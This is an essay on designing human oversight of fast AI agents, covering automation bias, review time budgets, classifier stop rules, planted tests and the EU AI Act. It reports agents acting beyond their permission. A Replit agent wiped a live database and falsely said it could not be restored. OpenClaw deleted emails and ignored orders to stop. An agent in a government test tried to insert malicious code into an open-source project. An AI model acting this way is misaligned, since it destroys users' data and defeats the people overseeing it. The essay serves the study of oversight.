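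The preference assigned for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, making analysts 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the favoured policy. The estimate is uncertain (P = 0.069, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to +35 points). The smaller effect might mean that people resist influence more on the decisions that matter most, but by the time analysts made their recommendation, the agent had already influenced the numbers they were looking at.

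Suppose the programme raised yields per hectare by 6%, but also raised costs, so that yield per dollar rose by only 1%. Using correct arithmetic, an analyst who measured yield per hectare would find that the programme passed the board's threshold, while one who measured yield per dollar would find that it failed. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

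A reader of the analysts' explanations would have learned little about this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from a property valuation experiment, in which listed prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the estate agents largely denied it.

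The analysts' silence about the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it without saying who suggested those reasons. Some analysts may have been persuaded and others may have just gone along, and the trial cannot distinguish between these cases.

The trial has other weaknesses. The recommendation had no consequences for anyone, and the analysts knew only what the researchers gave them about the cooperative. An analyst who had worked there for ten years might have had firmer views on which farms to count. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick, but small changes in the analysis could not explain an effect of 72 points.

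### How often do people interrupt an agent?

A user can let the agent run and interrupt it, instead of approving steps in advance. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, users who had completed around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.) The share of sessions run without any approval also rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40%.

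Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic sees as a form of active monitoring.

That is plausible, but experienced users may not be watching any more closely. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people interrupt only in sessions without approval prompts, because in other sessions they can stop the agent by rejecting a request. Doubling the share of sessions without prompts from 20% to 40% would double the overall interruption rate, from 5% to 10%, even if people interrupted those sessions no more often than before. That is close to what Anthropic observed.

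Most interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 of them by cause:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
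| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

The first row includes cases that matter for safety, such as telling the agent it is working on the wrong server, but also harmless ones, such as telling it where a file is. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt, so the share they caught cannot be calculated from this data.

Watching an agent work is practical for most turns, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. It is much less practical for the longest ones. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch commands scroll by for that long, and research on vigilance suggests that those who do will notice less as time goes on.

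Many users probably aren't watching their agents at all. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for a person to respond than working. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for human input causes 80% of the delays in sessions there. Users who were watching closely would often reply sooner, though some of the delay must come from people thinking about their answers.

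Field research on people who supervise agents is still scarce. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) names only two earlier studies of such work outside the laboratory. In one of them, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who oversee software agents. Faas and colleagues say that both studies mainly found harm to people's sense of mastery and autonomy. These findings are a reason to worry about supervision as a long-term job, but they do not show how many mistakes the developers stopped.

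### Can a person stop a deletion?

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin found out afterwards. The agent told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and got it back.

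Lemkin worked closely with the agent day after day, but this made no difference because the command had finished before there was anything to notice. He did much better at correcting the result, but only because he checked the agent's claim instead of accepting it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

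Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, did see the damage as it happened. In February 2026 she asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it there. Yue thought the software had condensed the earlier conversation to save space, because her inbox was so large, and had dropped her instruction to wait. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

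Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do in time to save some of her email. The failure came in the last stage of the time budget, when the system has to respond. The agent treated her order to stop as another message in a conversation it was already mishandling. Turning off the program worked because it did not depend on the agent obeying her.

These two people published their own accounts, and nobody writes up the many times a user pressed a key and an agent stopped. But the cases do show that a watcher needs time to step in, which there is when an agent deletes emails one after another but not when a single command wipes a whole database.

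Automatic checks can act before a command runs. Anthropic describes an agent that, during a long session, tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. An automatic classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example to promote the classifier, but a person watching the session would have had to spot the commands in the moment before they took effect.

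Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task of 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average. Someone watching the agent cannot undo these actions, so approval beforehand can help most with them.

### When does checking the result work?

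The best-documented success for a person checking an agent's work came in July 2026, when a test of agents' hacking abilities went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running the test. In what the institute describes as the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which outside contributions to accept, came under pressure to approve the code but noticed that something was wrong and refused.

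The maintainer had several advantages that an agent's user often lacks. The code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, so the maintainer had no need to hurry. The maintainer also knew the project, had not asked for the change, and had not spent an hour hearing the agent's reasons for it. Someone working with an agent may adopt its assumptions, as the analysts did, and then check the result against them.

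It is hard to say how much harm the refusal prevented. On 28 July the institute's security system flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour, according to 智东西's *Anthropic、OpenAI安全测试翻车* (2026), a Chinese summary of the institute's report. Stopping the agents would not have removed code the project had already accepted, but staff might have warned the maintainer before anyone used it.

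The institute's staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. That review took between several hours and several days, and it came too late to prevent any of the actions. The maintainer prevented the worst case by checking the agent's work before it took effect.

Finished work can also have faults that nobody can see by looking at it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, agents bought and sold goods for people without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the weaker agents got worse prices, but people rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.06 with the weaker model and 4.05 with the stronger one. Of 28 people who had used both,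 17 preferred the stronger agent's results and 11 the weaker one's, a split that chance could easily produce.

Those people saw the price their agent got but not the price a better agent would have got. A cooperative's board would have the same problem reading one of the analysts' recommendations. It could check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, even if another equally reasonable measure of productivity would have reversed the advice. Turner argues that analysts should be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. That explanation would at least show the board that the analysts had made a choice.

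### Is there time to check everything?

Agents can produce far more than their users can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. In a 40-hour week, that is 20 hours of reading, or about 290,000 words at 240 words a minute, roughly the length of three novels.

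The estimate is rough because, as Hochstein explains, it starts from the average amount of text an agent produces in a session, and much of that text is commentary that nobody needs to read. A person who asks for a two-page summary can check it, but it will leave out many of the choices behind it, including those the agent made without asking.

By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research teams, which would leave about three minutes. It also reports that the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

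There is no sign so far in the company's records that code quality has collapsed. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code at the same rate as code written by people. That is mildly reassuring, but engineers can reverse only the faults they find. If they read agents' code less carefully, they would miss more faults, and the two rates could still match.

Checking a sample takes less time, but it can be discouraging. Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything, partly because the university used them to update the assistant only once. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more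 interesting, and sharing examples with each other also helped, but they still doubted whether their comments mattered.

Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they missed. They described a situation like that of radiologists and other reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right. The maintainer, however, could see what a refusal achieved, because the code stayed out of the project.

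## How should human oversight of fast AI agents be designed?

Nobody can read everything a fast agent does, so designers have to decide which actions need human review and give the reviewer a fair chance of judging them well. Some designs limit the damage an agent can do before anyone reviews its actions. Others reserve review for a few actions, improve the evidence the reviewer sees, or measure how often the reviewer catches mistakes.

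### Limits on access and reversible actions

An agent fixing a failing test needs to read the project's code and run the tests, but it does not need the live customer database. A developer can give it a copy with invented customer records, so that a wrong command destroys no real customer data, whether or not anyone is watching. In their study of university tutors, Faas and colleagues call such decisions, made before the system runs, "anticipatory" oversight.

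Where the agent does need access, the developer can make its actions reversible. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without any check because, as Anthropic explains, users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. In the formula for a reviewer's value, limited access reduces p, the share of actions that are harmful, and reversibility reduces L, the loss from each harmful action, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

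The evidence for these limits comes from incidents, not trials. After its agent wiped Jason Lemkin's data, Replit announced the separation of development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion no matter how closely he was watching.

The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic describes the sandbox, an isolated space where an agent can work, as safe but laborious. Somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as sending an email to a customer, and an old version of a file helps only if someone notices the mistake before the system discards that version.

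### An automatic stop, then a human decision

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the software ends the session.

This leaves the fast part to the machine and gives the person a decision that can wait. Nuclear regulators divide the work similarly, relying on automatic systems first and on operators only later. The best evidence that a stop can help before anyone has diagnosed the problem comes from trading, where a five-second pause helped end the fall in futures prices during the flash crash. Anthropic does not report how much harm its limits have prevented.

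A stop rule also interrupts harmless work. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. At 2,000 actions a day in one continuous session, it would stop about every two and a half days. A higher limit would interrupt harmless work less often but let a malfunctioning agent run for longer.

Stopping an agent halfway through moving records between two databases can do damage, so designers have to choose points at which it can halt safely. The person who decides whether to resume also needs to know what the agent was trying to do and which rule stopped it. A message with only "Continue?" is another permission prompt, and most users will probably click yes.

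### Which actions deserve a person's time?

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, and its reviewer has 60 minutes to review them. Checking every action would leave 1.8 seconds for each, barely enough to read a short command. The reviewer could instead spend three minutes on each of 20 selected actions and let the other 1,980 go ahead.

People given too much to check may still try to check all of it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the AI seemed likely to make.

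Carefully reviewing 20 selected actions is better than glancing at all 2,000 only if the selection includes enough of the harmful ones. The overall catch rate is s × h, where s is the share of harmful actions included in the selection and h is the share of those that the reviewer stops. For a rough comparison, we can assume that a quick glance catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment with testers, and that a careful look catches 76%, as with the better interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Over 100 days, the agent would take 200 harmful actions.

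| Review plan | Harmful actions the selection includes | Harmful actions the reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds for every action | All 200 | 27 |
| Three minutes each, 20 chosen at random | 2 (1%) | 1 or 2 |
| Three minutes each, weak selection | 36 (18%) | 27 |
| Three minutes each, moderate selection | 100 (50%) | 76 |
| Three minutes each, good selection | 166 (83%) | 126 |

Carefully reviewing a random selection of actions is far worse than glancing at all of them. Careful review becomes better only when the selection includes more than about 18% of the harmful actions. Both borrowed catch rates are probably too high, because Anthropic's testers had no 1.8-second limit and half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe.

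Anthropic's classifier gives an idea of how well software can select actions for human review. Anthropic reports that its quick first check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, which would be 170 a day here and leave the reviewer about 21 seconds for each. After the slower second check, the rate falls to 0.4%, or eight a day, and the flagged actions still include 83% of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's small sample from real sessions. A reviewer could spend three minutes on each of those eight and finish in half an hour.

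However, the classifier can block those actions without a reviewer. If they went ahead whenever a reviewer approved them, the overall catch rate would fall from 83% to 63%, because the reviewer would wrongly approve some of the dangerous ones. The reviewer would also release most of the eight harmless actions, but that benefit doesn't justify the lower catch rate if, as Anthropic says, the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a wrongful block.

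The reviewer's hour is better used to check the actions that could do the most damage. Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, this agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, and reviewing each for three minutes would take 48 minutes.

This plan works only if irreversible actions cause most of the serious harm and the software can recognise them. A command to delete rows from a live database is easy to recognise, but a command to run a script may not be. The agent also has to wait for the reviewer each time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. This reduces interruptions but suits only changes that have not yet taken effect or are reversible.

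The reviewer would have 12 minutes left to check four of the remaining actions at random, in case the selection missed any harmful ones. But even if one in 1,000 of the remaining actions were harmful, four checks a day would find one only about once every 250 days.

### Independent evidence and a judgement of one's own

A reviewer with three minutes needs something to check the agent's request against. NORAD's officers had direct sensor readings, and the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had the original records. To help someone review an agent's request, ordinary software could count the rows a command would delete, or show what a file contains and where it came from. The best direct evidence for this design comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues. People judged requests better, though more slowly, when they saw the relevant history and consequences.

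An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw record of their actions. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer, a classifier, did worse at judging overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The company thinks this is partly because a shorter record is easier to read.

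Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An analyst might write down how to measure a farm's productivity before reading the agent's proposal. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. By comparing the person's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision, an organisation can also count how often the machine's advice led the person to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer.

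Evidence that this protects reviewers' independence is limited. In the randomised trial with professional analysts, those who had already taken a side were still much more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them. Some may have switched for good reasons, and fewer might have switched if they had committed to their view in writing.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to do part of the work the agent was supposed to save. That may be reasonable for a plan or a final recommendation, but not for hundreds of commands. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

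### Can planted mistakes measure the catch rate?

Airports test their baggage screeners during normal work. An X-ray machine occasionally adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the false threat; otherwise, staff search the bag.

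The technique is called threat image projection. The US Federal Aviation Administration prepared to test it at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) asked separately whether the technique would improve screeners' detection and whether it could measure how well they detected threats.

Threat image projection measures detection reasonably well. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a false image to about 3% of bags. The paper compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners passed 79% of the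 covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the false images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

But the scores made screeners look better than they were, because screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items. Some false images look artificial. For example, a bomb may lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lines up. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found such flaws in about one in six images. They estimated that without the poor alignment, screeners at the airport the images came from would have missed 12.8% of false threats instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, so the covert tests were probably harder for other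 reasons too.

Comparing individual screeners takes many images. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 214 images per screener on average. As scores rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart, so the comparison required more images.

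It is less certain that planted cases also make people better at the job. The airport study could not show this, because all its screeners saw false images. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, ran two small laboratory experiments on a task modelled on looking for tumours. They compared having two people check every image with having one person check each image and using the time saved for extra images with planted targets. The extra images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%.

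With the planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets, so they advised against a clinical trial. In earlier studies they describe, short bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability among baggage screeners and people checking for cervical cancer. However, the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

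An organisation could test an agent's reviewer in the same way, by occasionally showing them a realistic request to delete the wrong folder. The software would never carry out the request, and would afterwards tell the reviewer it was a test. Such tests should change reviewers' behaviour as well as measure it. In the earlier model of a reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the best threshold catches 0.7% of harmful actions when one in 1,000 is harmful. If planted cases looked just like real ones and raised that share to one in 20, the best threshold would catch 32%, while wrongly stopping about seven harmless actions in every 1,000.

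If one of the 20 actions a reviewer checks each day is a test, measuring that reviewer's catch rate over 100 tests would take 100 working days. If the reviewer caught 80, the 95% confidence interval would be about 71% to 87%. A team that needs only its average catch rate can get it much sooner by combining everyone's results. The team should also plant harmless actions that look alarming, to measure how often reviewers stop actions they should allow. The airport system could not measure this because it recorded only hits and misses.

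Planted tests have other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use the data to judge staff. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to learn what the false images look like. Screeners who see threats only in tests may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the machine shows that it added no false image, so Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

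Someone also has to use the test results. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that airports were not sending all their data on false images to the national database, which limited its use for training. Managers also have to choose a remedy that works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a study of simulated baggage screening, professional screeners who worked for an hour without a break performed as well as those who took breaks, though the breaks reduced distress.

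### Should people stop approving routine actions?

Anthropic wants automated checks to replace most routine approval. It bases this on the experiment in which testers caught few of the dangerous commands its classifier had missed. It argues that an imperfect classifier is useful if it makes agents much safer than they would be with no checks.

Mitchell and colleagues think the prompts fail because developers designed them around the agent instead of the reviewer. They would give reviewers fewer but better decisions, questions that make them think (such as what evidence would change their mind), regular practice doing the task unaided, and no productivity targets that reward quick approval. They also worry that if developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work when training agents, the agents may learn to produce more of the fluent but weak plans that tired reviewers approve.

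They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a fair distinction, but it does not show that their remedies work. Their position paper collects ideas from other fields and proposes some new ones, but does not test them together.

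The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, and Anthropic keeps a person for the most serious decisions. For routine commands, Anthropic has the stronger case because it has measured how both people and the classifier perform. But its testers used a conventional prompt, so we can infer little from the experiment about what reviewers could do with better evidence and fewer decisions. A trial comparing the classifier alone with the classifier plus a redesigned review of irreversible actions would address the remaining disagreement.

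### Who answers for the agent's mistakes?

Some people value a human reviewer even when the reviewer catches few of the errors, because they think somebody should be accountable. A rejected job applicant can ask a named person to explain the decision and reconsider it, but cannot hold a classifier responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger in this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a human operator who may have had little control takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Three Mile Island is one of Elish's examples. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent.

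Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they could have done better. Faas and colleagues' study of AI grading cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer with 1.8 seconds for each action can reject it but rarely knows enough to recognise the risk. Holding that person responsible for all 2,000 actions would make them a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

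A reviewer who gets three minutes and good evidence for each of 16 irreversible actions could fairly be held responsible for those decisions. The manager who let the other 1,984 actions go ahead without human review should be held responsible for that choice. Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. The safety driver in Tempe could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road, but Uber had done little to make sure she was.

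### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks for more than the powers to override and stop a high-risk system, and its main requirements fit the evidence unevenly:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions | People miss a larger share of malfunctions when these are rare |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Teaching people about it reduced wrong actions but not missed problems |
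| Interpret the output correctly | Showing history and consequences helps considerably |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Most bail judges made results worse by overriding |
| Stop the system | This helps only if there is time and the stop does not depend on the system's cooperation |

The article does not set a minimum catch rate, a maximum workload or a minimum time per decision. A provider could therefore supply every control on the list to a reviewer who has no realistic chance of using them. Planted tests and a measured time budget would give regulators better evidence of effective oversight than a stop button does.

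The article also does not require a person to approve every action. It requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so designers could automate checks on routine actions and reserve human approval for a few. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That should catch some individual mistakes, but two people looking at the same blurred image may both be wrong. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

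These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because the Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for, a coding agent that can delete a company's database may never fall under Article 14.
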